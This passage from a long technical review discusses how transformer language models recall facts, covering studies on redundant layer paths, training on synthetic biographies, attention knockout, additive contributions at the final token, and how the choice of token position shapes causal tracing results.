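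The Google DeepMind researchers could not explain how the weights of these five MLPs, with about 50,000 neurons, assign the right sport to each athlete. In a later post, they argue that there may be no explanation of the usual kind. People can understand an intermediate step in a network when it represents a property that many inputs share and that helps with the answer, like a vertical edge in an image. Pure memorization has no such shared property. Each neuron is then effectively a table with a number for every athlete, and the network adds up the tables so that the right sport scores highest. The argument doesn't fully apply to athletes, whose names carry some hints about their sport, and it doesn't rule out a readable design such as one neuron per athlete. But nothing in training particularly favors a readable design, so the failure isn't very surprising.

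### Several routes to the same fact

One can also ask which layers a name has to pass through without understanding the neurons inside them. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model they used 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly with a single token. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German". The search works as follows:

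1. Copy the name's state after some layer into all higher layers, so that the name gets no further processing. The lowest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the endpoint.
2. Run a matching prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", and save the states at his name.
3. Start from the embedding of Merkel's name and feed it directly into the highest layer that still allows the right answer. The skipped layers receive the states for Gates, so anything that other tokens read from them points to the wrong person.
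4. Repeat from the layer just reached until the name's state needs no further processing.

In the illustration for this prompt, Merkel's embedding can go straight into layer 4, and the output of layer 4 can go straight into layer 8. If the embedding goes straight into layer 5 instead, the model wrongly answers "English".

The researchers then repeated the search without the endpoint from step 1, so it could continue into deeper layers. It found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table compares these alternative paths with the primary ones. Path lengths count the embedding as a step.

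| Average over prompts | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Steps in the path | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

Hardly any fact needed only one layer. The word "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, because 78.6% of Qwen's primary paths skip at least one layer, compared with 33.1% of Llama's. The other two thirds of Llama's primary paths are unbroken runs of early layers.

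The paths are also partly interchangeable. Hochman and colleagues joined the beginning of a primary path to the end of an alternative one and found at least one working combination for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. Sometimes a single layer in one path seems to do what several layers do in another.

This makes it hard to name one layer as the place where the model retrieves a fact. Several layers are each necessary within a path, so an experiment that tests only one of them might make it look like the place of retrieval. The same layer may be unnecessary in another path. Even if layer 14 can help produce "German" when the researchers force the computation through it, it may not contribute in an ordinary run. Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the model normally uses its alternative paths or whether they are leftovers from training. Their search tries only some combinations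 of layers, so it probably missed some paths.

The layer numbers also depend on the intervention. Filling the skipped layers with the latest state from Merkel's own path, instead of the states for Gates, hardly changed Llama's primary paths. The alternative paths remained about as long but ended, on average, near layer 18 instead of layer 14. The number of processing steps therefore seems more stable than the depth at which they happen.

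I think Hochman and colleagues go too far in taking the endpoint to mean that the attribute is fully available there. Step 1 stops further processing at the name, but the tokens after it keep all their layers and could complete the recall from a state that mainly identifies Merkel. In the T-REx probes of Ravfogel and colleagues, which included Llama 3.1 8B, the answer was easiest to read about three quarters of the way up, around layer 24, whereas the average endpoint in the same model is below layer 5. Both results can be right if the rest of the model can use an early state, while the answer becomes explicit only gradually.

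Further tests support the view that the computation is more spread out. The researchers put the final state of the primary path into all higher layers and the states for Gates into all lower ones. Llama then failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on about 56%. So in roughly half the cases the final state was not enough, and the model also needed information that other tokens pick up from the name at lower layers. About 15% of all paths needed correct information to leave the name as early as layer 0, which the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps later tokens sometimes receive the raw name, and part of the lookup happens there.

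They also used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe it, to check whether the model first identifies the person. Patchscopes recovered the full name somewhere along the primary path for only 12.9% of the multi-token names in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. This is evidence against the model identifying Angela Merkel and then looking up her language, though the method may fail to decode an identity that is there.

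The study's notation lets one index stand for all the tokens of a name, so the results describe the name as a whole and may not isolate its last token. The length of the path varied with the relation. The path to a continent sometimes took fewer layers than the path to a company's headquarters, but the order of difficulty differed between the two models.

### Why models learn to do this at the name

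The causal mask prevents a model from doing this work before the end of a name, but it doesn't explain why the model does it so soon after that. At "le", the model could just identify the building, then retrieve its location after "in the city of", which would avoid retrieving facts it never uses. Experiments with invented people suggest that the early retrieval is partly due to the training text.

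In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 100,000 made-up people. In the simplest dataset, each person had one biography, which always gave the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work in that order. The models memorized these texts almost perfectly. But after further training on questions about half of the people, they correctly answered an average of only 9.7% of questions about the other half. When each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences, the models answered 96.6% correctly.

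Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the model's last layer at the word just before each attribute to find where the attributes became readable. When the model was trained on one fixed biography per person, the classifiers could hardly predict the employer (about 2% accuracy) until the word directly before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university, rather than to the person. When it was trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all six attributes almost perfectly from the earliest position tested, before any of them had appeared in the text. That position comes a few words after the name, and those words may cue the next attribute, but they don't cue the other five. They report the same pattern at the name itself, where varied training text leads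 the model to encode a person's attributes almost linearly.

This seems to depend on which clues are reliably available. In biographies with a fixed order, the employer always follows the same birth date and university, so these predict it as well as the name does. In shuffled biographies, the employer may come first, and then the name is the only clue. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a dataset whose sentences came in fixed pairs, such as university before major, while the order of the pairs varied. Classifiers predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the first had appeared. Order also seems to matter more than wording. Five reworded biographies in the same order gave 41% on the questions, while five shuffled copies of the same sentences gave 70%.

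Text about the Space Needle is presumably more like the shuffled biographies, since thousands of pages mention it in different ways. A little-known person with one short web page is closer to the fixed biography. But not every subject needs varied text of its own. When Allen-Zhu and Li varied the biographies of only some people, the models also became better at answering questions about the others. Even with one fixed biography each, mixing questions about half of the people into the original training led to 86.6% accuracy on questions about the other half.

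*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tracks an eight-layer transformer as it learns from similar biographies with shuffled sentences. The model first learned which answers are common, such as which cities occur as birthplaces. It then made no visible progress for a while before it began to learn facts about individuals. This plateau lasted longer when the data included more people, almost in proportion to their number.

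Zucchet and colleagues explain the plateau by how corrections travel through the model during training. When the model predicts the wrong birthplace, training sends a correction backwards along the connections that carried information forwards. If the token that predicts the birthplace attends little to the name, the correction spreads over irrelevant words. Once that token attends to the name, the correction reaches the position where the model has gathered the name's tokens, and training can adjust the shared MLP weights to respond to that combination with the right attributes.

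To test this, they saved a model at various points in its training, then trained a new model from scratch, forcing it to use the saved model's attention weights. With weights from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau and started learning individual facts much sooner. Weights from very early in training worked worse than those of an untrained model, probably because the early model attends to the words that express the relation, which are enough for guessing a typical answer. This is causal evidence that attention patterns control how quickly the model learns facts. There is weaker evidence that attention to the name is responsible, because it comes from observing how attention weights change during training, and attention weights don't show what information the heads carry.

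## What does the final token contribute?

The model computes its prediction from the vector at the final token, "of", so anything it recalls at the subject's last token, "le", must reach "of" to affect the answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLPs retrieve the subject's properties first and attention in the upper layers then copies them to the final token, which does little more than receive the answer. But the vector at "of" passes through the same MLPs as the one at "le", and it is the only one with access to the whole prompt, so the model could do part of the recall there.

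The two views differ on where "Seattle" first appears. If the final token only collects information from the subject, the state at "le" must contain Seattle in some form before attention moves it to "of". If the final token adds knowledge, the weights applied at "of" must supply information that the state at "le" lacked. That could be the link between the building and its city, or just a list of cities to choose from.

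### Blocking attention to the subject

Geva and colleagues used a method they call attention knockout to test whether information goes directly from the subject to the final token. To stop the final token from attending to "le" in a given layer, they set its attention score for "le" to minus infinity in every head, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. Each head then spreads its attention over the remaining tokens. Unlike causal tracing, knockout removes a connection from a normal run, so it tests whether that connection is necessary.

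Blocking a single layer would prove little, because the same information could pass in the layer before or after. The researchers blocked nine adjacent layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, a little under a fifth of each network, and moved this window through the model. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it had completed correctly.

Hiding the subject from the final token in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 0.50 to 0.20. Hiding the tokens outside the subject lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop at lower layers. This layer order was the same whether the relation came before or after the subject in the prompt. The final token's state therefore seems to first take in what the prompt asks for and then information from the subject, which would allow attention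 heads to extract a particular attribute from the subject.

Knockout shows which connections the model needs, but not what information they carry. The subject's state might contain the finished answer, or only a description of the building from which later layers work out the city. The tokens outside the subject carry more than the relation. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", every token from "is" to "city" can attend to "le" and pass on information from it. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information can leak this way, since blocking attention in a window of layers doesn't undo what moved in earlier layers. But such leaks would make the direct connection look less important than it is, so they don't weaken the main result.

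The information that later tokens get from the name in early layers also rarely seems to be enough. Hochman and colleagues found the layer at which the name needs no further processing, then replaced its states above that layer with those of a different subject. Llama and Qwen both failed on more than 99% of the prompts, so later tokens must still draw on the name after its state is ready. The test is harsh, though, because the replacement also supplied evidence for a wrong answer.

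### How often attention delivers the answer itself

To find out what information attention moves to the final token, Geva and colleagues took the vector that each attention sublayer adds there and used it to rank the vocabulary, as they had done with the subject's states. They counted an extraction event when the top-ranked token matched the model's prediction. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention sublayer produced an extraction event for 68.2% of the prompts, and on average about two layers per prompt did. The MLPs at the final token produced one for 31.3% of the prompts.

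Attention is thus the more common route, but sometimes the answer ranked first in an MLP's output and in no attention sublayer's output. In these cases, several attention outputs may have added up to the answer although none ranked it first, or the MLP may have completed the recall.

The researchers then combined the two methods and counted extraction events by attention while hiding some of the tokens.

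| Tokens hidden from the final token | Prompts with an extraction event |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2% |
| All except the last subject token and the final token itself | 44.4% |
| Only the final token itself | 39.4% |
| Only the last subject token | 37.7% |
| The whole subject | 30.2% |

The final token received the answer more often when it could attend only to itself and the last subject token than when it could attend to everything except the subject. This is good evidence that these two positions matter. Blocking the final token from attending to itself also reduced extraction a lot, which is surprising if it only collects information from other positions, though some of the drop may come from heads redirecting their attention to unhelpful tokens. When the final token couldn't attend to any of the subject, 30.2% of the prompts still had an extraction event. For some of these prompts, the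 answer probably reached the final token through the words between it and the subject. For others, the relation alone may have been enough for a good guess.

The answer's average rank was only about 1,000 in the subject's state, but it ranked first in the attention output. A few very poor ranks can distort an average, but the attention heads still seem to do more than copy the answer. They have to put it into a form the model can output and favour it over everything else in the subject's state.

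Some heads may even contain the fact. A head transforms each state it reads with two fixed matrices, and their product W determines what the head adds for a given input. If E holds the token embeddings, then

G = EᵀWE

is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the entry in the row for "Beats" and the column for "Apple" measures how strongly the head would promote "Apple" if it attended to the bare embedding of "Beats". Geva and colleagues checked whether the answer was among the ten strongest entries for any token in the subject's name. For 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head that passed this test. In GPT-2 XL there were 150 such heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the ones that came up most often held hundreds of these links.

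The model probably doesn't store facts like these only in the MLPs, because the attention weights it uses to read the subject also link the subject to the answer. However, the table G is only an approximation, because a real head reads a state that many layers have already changed. A link in the head's weights also doesn't prove that the prediction depended on it.

The heads also depend on the earlier processing of the subject. When the researchers gave later attention sublayers the subject's states from early layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. Using early states for the other tokens reduced the rate less. For these tokens, the extraction rate was about 5% with bare embeddings but 59% with states from after the first layer, so the words that express the relation seem to need little processing before the final token can use them.

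### Corrupting the relation instead of the subject

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, argue that research on factual recall has concentrated on the subject and neglected what the model recalls from the relation. They changed causal tracing to add noise to the relation instead of the subject. They then restored MLP or attention outputs one position at a time, using 1,000 facts for GPT-2 XL.

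Nearly all of the effect was at the final token. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output there raised the probability of the answer by 2.23 percentage points, averaged over the layers, and no other position exceeded 0.06 points. In GPT-J, the increase was 3.15 points at the final token and again at most 0.06 elsewhere. In Llama-2, the increase at the final token was only 0.06 points, compared with at most 0.02 at other positions.

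Liu and colleagues conclude that the final token is decisive for processing the relation, but much of the contrast between it and the subject follows from the experiment's design. In "The Space Needle is in the city of", noise on the words after the subject cannot change any state from "The" to "le", because the causal mask keeps these tokens from attending to later ones. Restoring an output at "le" then replaces a vector with an identical copy, so the effect is exactly zero regardless of what the model recalls there. The effect can differ from zero only in prompts that put part of the relation before the subject. The low values at the subject are therefore no evidence against recall there. The final token also has an advantage over the other relation tokens, because an output restored there goes straight into the state from which the model predicts, while outputs at "in" or "city" must first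 pass through attention. In Llama-2, the effects are so small at every position that the comparison hardly supports any conclusion.

The same study provides better evidence about what the final token's state contains. For each relation, the researchers collected 200 attributes from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and calculated what share of the state's top 50 tokens were among them. In GPT-2 XL, this share rose from the first layer to about layer 36 and then levelled off. Switching off the MLPs at the final token lowered this share much more than switching off attention did. For the Space Needle prompt, this would mean that the state at "of" comes to favour the names of many cities, mainly because of the MLPs at that token.

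Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the model extracts the right answer from these relation attributes. They also used this idea to design edits at the final token. The attributes they collected included the answer for 68% of the facts in GPT-2 XL and 83% in GPT-J, but this share depends on which attributes they collected, not on how the model works. They also found that the answer's rank improved through the layers as the share of relation attributes rose, with a rank correlation of 0.97 in GPT-2 XL and 0.73 in GPT-J. Almost anything that helps the prediction would increase through the layers, so this correlation is weak evidence that the answer's rank depends on the attributes. And a list of cities would be much the same for every building, so it can't explain why the model prefers Seattle to Chicago.

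### Contributions that add up

If the final token supplies a list of cities and the subject supplies facts about one building, the model could combine them by adding them together. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports evidence for this, mainly from Pythia 2.8B. The prompts included "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of".

Because the final state is a running sum and the model scores each possible next token with an approximately linear map, the score for "Italy" is roughly a sum of separate contributions from heads and MLPs. A head's output is in turn a sum over the tokens it attends to, so Chughtai and colleagues could divide it further:

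contribution of token j through one head = wⱼ (hⱼW) · u

Here wⱼ is the head's attention weight for token j, hⱼ is the state it reads there, W is the head's matrix as before, and u is the output vector for "Italy". For each relation, the researchers compared the average contribution from the subject's tokens with that from the relation's tokens. They called a head a subject head if the first was more than ten times the second, a relation head if the second was more than ten times the first, and mixed otherwise.

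Subject heads promote facts about the subject, even facts irrelevant to the prompt. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan when the prompt is about his country. Relation heads promote many countries regardless of the landmark, and mixed heads do some of both. The MLPs at the final token resemble the relation heads, since they raise the scores of many countries without raising the right one more than the rest. Both kinds of contribution raise the score of "Italy", giving it the highest total, although most of the contributions would not be enough alone.

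Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a classifier for multiples of 6 that adds one point if a number is even and another if it is divisible by 3, then subtracts 1.5 from the total. Only multiples of 6 get a positive score, even though no single part of the classifier tests for divisibility by 6.

This differs from Geva and colleagues' account, in which the final token uses the relation to select one attribute from the subject's state. A subject head that promotes "basketball" when the question is about a country isn't selecting by relation, and "basketball" loses only because nothing else promotes it. Both accounts may be partly right, since the relation sometimes affects how strongly subject heads attend to the subject, so some selection can happen before the addition. Addition may also explain why, for nearly a third of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, no single attention sublayer ranked the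 answer first.

On the additive account, the final token adds general knowledge about what counts as a country. The link between the Colosseum and Italy still comes through the subject. This fits the relation attributes that Liu and colleagues found, and it doesn't require the final token's MLPs to store facts about individual buildings.

The evidence has some gaps. The formula measures only direct contributions to the score, so it misses cases where an MLP changes what a later head reads. It also assigns each contribution to the token a head reads from, even if the information originally came from another token. By the middle layers, the state at "country" may already contain information about the Colosseum, and Chughtai and colleagues think this is why mixed heads often favour the right answer even in what they read from the relation. They wrote their fairly small dataset by hand and counted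 an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. Their preliminary results also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make the division less clean.

### The request and the answer in the same state

To predict "Seattle", the model must represent at the final token what the prompt asks for and, eventually, the answer. Three 2026 studies examine these two kinds of information in newer models or with more controlled facts.

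*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) examined which activations at the position just before the object reveal the relation, in three Llama models and one Qwen model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes on five examples per relation to tell five relations apart, so chance accuracy was 20%. Probes that used the separate outputs of the attention heads reached about 90% to 91%. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes used only what each head had read from the subject's last token, and to about 60% when those contributions were summed across heads.

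Most of the information about the relation therefore reaches this position from tokens other than the subject's last one. The remaining 60% to 65% doesn't mean that the model has identified the relation when it processes "le". A subject's type can hint at the relation, since a star may belong to a constellation but has no mother. The prompts in this study also began with the full text, with blanks for both names, so the subject's last token could attend to the words expressing the relation. In a harder test with 16 relations, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) for Llama 3.1 8B was about 99% for constellations but only 40% for the vague relation "part of". Popovič and Färber note that tracing a probe's decision to certain heads and tokens explains the probe and not the model. Their results also concern only the relation, which a probe can identify perfectly from a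 state that doesn't contain the object.

The final token can also determine whether the model retrieves a fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained Pythia 410M on invented countries and capitals, always in sentences like "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.7% of the time but never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". Replacing the final token's state in the second prompt with its state from the first raised accuracy to 96.3%. The opposite replacement lowered accuracy on the first prompt to 2.3%.

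The replacement state didn't have to come from the same fact. In layer 4, a state from a prompt about another country gave 95.1%, and a state from a prompt about a currency gave 94.6%. So the state can't have contained the capital, and instead supplied something like a signal to retrieve it. Much of that signal at layer 4 came from the final word, since a state from a prompt with no country in it still gave 73.4%. By layer 6 this had fallen to 2%, while states from prompts about some country gave 70% to 78%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect, presumably because that state already held the necessary information under both phrasings. The models are small and learned these facts in a brief round of extra training, so the effect may be weaker for facts that a model saw in thousands of forms during training. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, which handled such prompts better to begin with,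 the replacement that nearly eliminated correct answers in Pythia left accuracy at 55%.

Neither of these studies tests whether the answer forms at the final token. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *From Parameters to Answers*. They asked the 36-layer model Qwen2.5 3B which continent a country is in, and separated the final token's state into one part for the answer and one for the request. To find the answer part, they averaged the states for countries on each of three continents and used the two directions that best distinguished the averages. To find the request part, they took the difference between the states for two countries, such as Kenya and China, and removed the answer directions and one other direction related to choosing between options in the prompt.

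They then either deleted the request part, by moving it to the midpoint between the two countries, or reversed it, by moving it to the other country's side. They subtracted the damage from the most harmful of eight random changes of the same size, and tested 96 questions about 24 new pairs of countries. The main results, by layer, were:

- The request part distinguished the two countries on every question from the first layer onwards, but changing it had a clear effect on the answer only from layer 28.
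- Its size relative to the whole state began a steady rise at layer 21, from about 1% to about 10% at layer 28.
- The answer directions favoured the right continent for 70% of the questions at layer 21, 97% at layer 28 and all of them at layer 33. Deleting this part began to damage the answer at layer 27.

The answer therefore becomes clear at the final token over many layers, and the request begins to affect the prediction before that process ends. Gradual growth alone doesn't decide between the two views, because attention could bring a finished answer to the final token a little at a time. The reversal is stronger evidence. When the researchers reversed the request at layer 32 in a question about Kenya, the answer part of the state at layer 36 moved towards Asia. The prompt didn't mention China, so attention had no token for China to draw on. Layers above 32 must have produced the change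 from the altered state and the rest of a prompt about Kenya, as one would expect if weights used at the final token can link a country to its continent.

Another possible explanation is that the request part contained some information about Asia in another form, and the later layers only translated it. Wei and colleagues point out that the two answer directions don't capture everything the model represents about continents. The effect was also modest. Reversal changed the preferred answer on 15 of the 96 questions and deletion on none, although replacing the whole state with the one for the other country changed all 96. Deleting the request had no statistically clear effect on the answer part at layer 36. The experiment shows that the request can steer the answer, but not that the model normally needs the request part to form it.

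Wei and colleagues also compared Qwen with Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B on questions that named two countries and asked about the first or the second. In all three models, deleting the answer part continued to do damage through the late layers, while deleting a general direction for "first or second" did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones. The models seem to depend first on the request and then on the answer. But in Qwen, deleting a direction fitted to each pair of countries, instead of the general one, still did considerable damage in layers 32 to 36. Those deletions were also about five times as large, so it isn't clear whether the direction or the size made the difference. Llama had no sustained range of layers in which the request affected the answer, and the researchers ran the full set of tests with single-country questions only on Qwen.

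## How does the choice of position change the layer and component that a study reports?

Two studies of the same model can report different layers and components for factual recall, even when their measurements agree, because they looked at different token positions. In GPT-2 XL, using the same prompts and noise, Meng and colleagues found large effects for the MLPs around layer 17 at the last subject token and for attention around layer 32 at the final token. These results would seem to contradict each other if the token positions were left out.

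### One table, several answers

The results of a causal trace can be arranged in a table E(token, layer, component). Each entry is the indirect effect of restoring one kind of output at one token, either at a single layer or in a window around it. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", with seven tokens, 48 layers and three kinds of output (hidden state, MLP and attention), the table has 1,008 entries. The claim "the model recalls the fact at layer 17" specifies only the layer, so whoever makes it must have fixed the token and component or summarized over them.

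The averages for GPT-2 XL show how much this matters. Each row below gives the largest entry in a different part of the same table.

| Where one looks | Largest entry | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Last subject token, MLP or attention outputs | MLPs around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
| Final token, MLP or attention outputs | Attention around layer 32 | about 8.0 points |
| MLP outputs at any token | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 points |
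| Attention outputs at any token | Final token, around layer 32 | about 8.0 points |
| MLP or attention outputs at any token | Attention at the final token, around layer 32 | about 8.0 points |
| Hidden states at any token | Final token, last layer | 18.6 points |

If a study ranked sublayers by their importance for recalling facts, without specifying a token position, attention around layer 32 would come first and the middle MLPs second. If it ranked hidden states the same way, the last layer at the final token would always come first, because restoring that state restores the prediction.

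Outputs restored at the final token have a shorter route to the prediction, so the gap between 8.0 and 6.6 points doesn't show that attention does more of the recall. Comparing layers or components within one row of the grid is safer than comparing them across rows.

### What a maximum over tokens hides

Hase and colleagues needed one tracing effect per layer, because they wanted to compare it with the success of edits at that layer. They took the largest MLP effect at any token:

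M(l) = max over tokens i of E(i, l, MLP)

Taking the maximum over tokens at each layer turns the grid into a single curve, but neighbouring points on the curve can come from different tokens. The value at layer 6 might come from "le" and the value at layer 20 from "of". For 652 facts that GPT-J knows, Hase and colleagues plotted the layer at which each curve peaked. Many peaks were at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that editing methods usually target. A peak at layer 18 could mean that the model processes the subject's name late, or that a token after the name has the largest effect there. They reached the same conclusion about editing when they repeated their comparison using only the last subject token, so taking the maximum didn't change that conclusion, but it still can't show at which layer a model processes the subject.

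Reporting only a curve's peak also hides how broad the curve is. Hase and colleagues called a fact's effects concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak reached half the peak's height. Only 74 of the 652 facts met this condition, which suggests that most of the curves are broad, though restoring five layers at a time made the condition harder to meet. An effect that came entirely from one middle layer would appear in all five windows containing that layer, so four other layers would be as high as the peak and the fact would fail the test.

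### Averages, sums and names of different lengths

Averaging over tokens can hide a large effect at a single token. If restoring an MLP window adds 6.6 points at one of seven tokens and nothing at the others, the average is 0.9 points. In a prompt twice as long, the average would be half that, even though nothing about the subject had changed. Negative effects at some tokens would lower it further.

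A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to perform a task. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually give each connection one score, summed over all token positions, and keep the connections with the highest scores. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured how much this summing distorts results.

Haklay and colleagues tested how the method of combining scores across positions changes the ranking of connections in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They ranked the connections first by adding the scores, so that positive and negative scores at different positions could cancel, and then by adding absolute values. Of the connections in the top 1%, 17.1% differed between the two rankings. As a control,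 they used the same ranking method on different subsets of the data, and only 3.9% differed. They also compared sums over positions with the largest value at any position, to see whether sums favour connections that matter slightly at many tokens over those that matter greatly at one. Here the top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% in the control.

Their alternative scores each connection separately at each position. It gives attention between two tokens three scores. One is for the value, the content that a head copies from the earlier token. The other two are for the key and the query, which the head compares to set how much it attends to that token. In a factual prompt, this could separate two reasons why attention at the final token matters. Damage to the subject might change what the heads copy from "le", or whether they attend to "le" at all. Causal tracing can't distinguish the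 two because it restores the whole attention output.

On a task about completing years, the position-aware circuits matched the full model's predictions about as well as ordinary circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. None of the three tasks that Haklay and colleagues tested involved recalling facts, so the results show that ignoring positions can mislead, but not how much it does so for factual prompts such as those about the Space Needle.

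Keeping positions separate is also difficult because subjects have different numbers of tokens. The fourth token might be the end of the name in one prompt and a verb in another, so averaging by position number would mix results from unrelated tokens. Meng and colleagues therefore averaged by role, with separate groups for the first, middle and last tokens of the subject and for the final token of the prompt. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) extends this to prompts that contain a retrieved passage, using 11 groups. These include the first, middle and last tokens of the object where the passage mentions it.

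Grouping tokens by role is reasonable, but the last-token group contains exactly one token from every prompt, while the middle group can contain none or several. If the third token of a five-token name is decisive, averaging it with its neighbours makes its effect look weaker, whereas a decisive last token keeps its full effect. The average map may therefore exaggerate the contrast between the last token and the rest of the name, although it can't create an effect at the last token where there is none.

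Haklay and colleagues use a more general version of this idea. They divide every prompt for a task into the same sequence of labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject, and then add up the scores within each span. For factual recall, a single span for the whole name would combine the score of the subject's last token, which Meng and colleagues found important, with the scores of the name's other tokens. Results from the year-completion task hint that this could make circuits less faithful. Small circuits were less faithful when the labels put all four digits of the starting year in a single span than when they separated the first two digits from the last two.

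The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt, so "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The city that is home to the Space Needle is" would need separate analyses. This restriction makes sense for facts, because the state at "le" can reflect the relation only in the second prompt.

### Effects that the design fixes in advance

Some entries in the table are the same for every GPT-style model, whatever it has learned. They lie along the edges of the grid of hidden states:

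| Token whose hidden state is restored | Effect before the first layer | Effect after the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Any token before the subject | Zero | Zero |
| A token of the subject | Usually above zero | Zero |
| A token between the subject and the final token | Zero | Zero |
| The final token | Zero | The total effect |

The entries for the final token explain why Meng and colleagues found its strong effects unsurprising. By the same reasoning, other tokens outside the subject have no noise to undo before the first layer. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry the state of any non-final token to the prediction. Tokens before the subject have no effect at any layer because the causal mask keeps the noise from reaching them.

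The map of hidden states must therefore begin at the subject and end at the final token. If a model did nothing at "le" except identify the building, and looked up the city in its last few MLPs at "of", its map would also show strong effects at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late ones. The broad two-site outline shows that information travels from the subject to the end of the prompt, as it must in any model that uses the subject, but it doesn't show where the model retrieves the fact.

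The design leaves open which token of the subject matters most, at which layers the information moves, and which components process or carry it. Meng and colleagues' evidence for their hypothesis comes mainly from their results on these three questions, such as the contrast between 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention at the last subject token.

Even the layer where the effect peaks can depend on the design. When the subject is a single token, such as "France" in "The capital of France is", restoring its embedding removes all the noise, so the effect before the first layer equals the total effect. Restoring the token's state at a later layer usually helps less, because the words after it have already picked up some noisy information. The curve for this token would therefore start at its peak and fall to zero.

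For a name of several tokens, restoring only the last token's embedding helps less, because the rest of the name is still noisy. The effect of restoring the last token can rise in later layers, as attention gathers clean information from the whole name into that token and the MLPs process it. The effect falls once attention has copied the necessary information to later tokens. The peak at layer 15 that Meng and colleagues found for hidden states probably reflects the balance between this rise and fall. A model that gathered the name's information in earlier layers could have an earlier peak even if its MLPs retrieved the fact at the same layer.

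### When the subject comes last

The last subject token and the final token can be the same token. This is rare in ordinary English sentences, which tend to put a verb or a punctuation mark between the name and the answer, but it can happen in a list such as "Colosseum Rome, Louvre Paris, Space Needle". The model should continue with "Seattle", which it predicts from its state at "le", the last token of "Needle".

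With noise on "Space Needle" only, the effect of restoring the hidden state at "le" must reach the total effect after the last layer. The usual fall in the upper layers can't occur, because the information doesn't have to move to another token. This pattern follows from the token's position at the end of the prompt, so it isn't evidence that the last subject token stays important throughout the network.

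The sublayer results would be harder to interpret too. Attention in the upper layers could still have a large effect at "le", for example by bringing in information from the earlier pairs, which show that the list matches landmarks with cities. The MLPs at "le" might process the name in early layers and help to select a city in later ones. Position helps to separate these steps in the usual prompt, where they mostly take place in different rows, but in the list only the layer can separate them.

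This overlap depends on models predicting the next token from the current one. Masked diffusion models instead fill in blanks in a text, and the blank for the answer has its own position. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a late site at that answer position, which is separate from the last subject token even when the subject comes directly before the blank.

### The last token of the name or the last damaged token

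The original experiment may also be flawed because it adds noise only to the subject's tokens, which makes the last subject token the last noisy one too. Restoring a state may help most at the boundary between noisy and clean tokens, wherever that boundary lies.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the strongest effects depend on the boundary between noised and clean tokens by also adding noise to the token after the subject, such as "is" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". If the effects depend on the boundary, the strongest ones should move to "is". Instead, they stayed concentrated at the last subject token, and the MLPs remained important there, both for individual prompts and in averages. The effects did become somewhat weaker overall, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the model losing part of the relation.

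The test is good evidence against the boundary explanation, especially because the causal mask lets "is" attend to the entire name, so the model could have gathered the name there instead. However, the test uses the same kind of noise and the same measure of success as the original experiment, and both affect how much the last subject token stands out.

The measure of success matters more than one might expect. Meng and colleagues measured the change in the answer's probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. If the right answer is "Paris" and the alternative is "Rome", then

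logit difference = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome)

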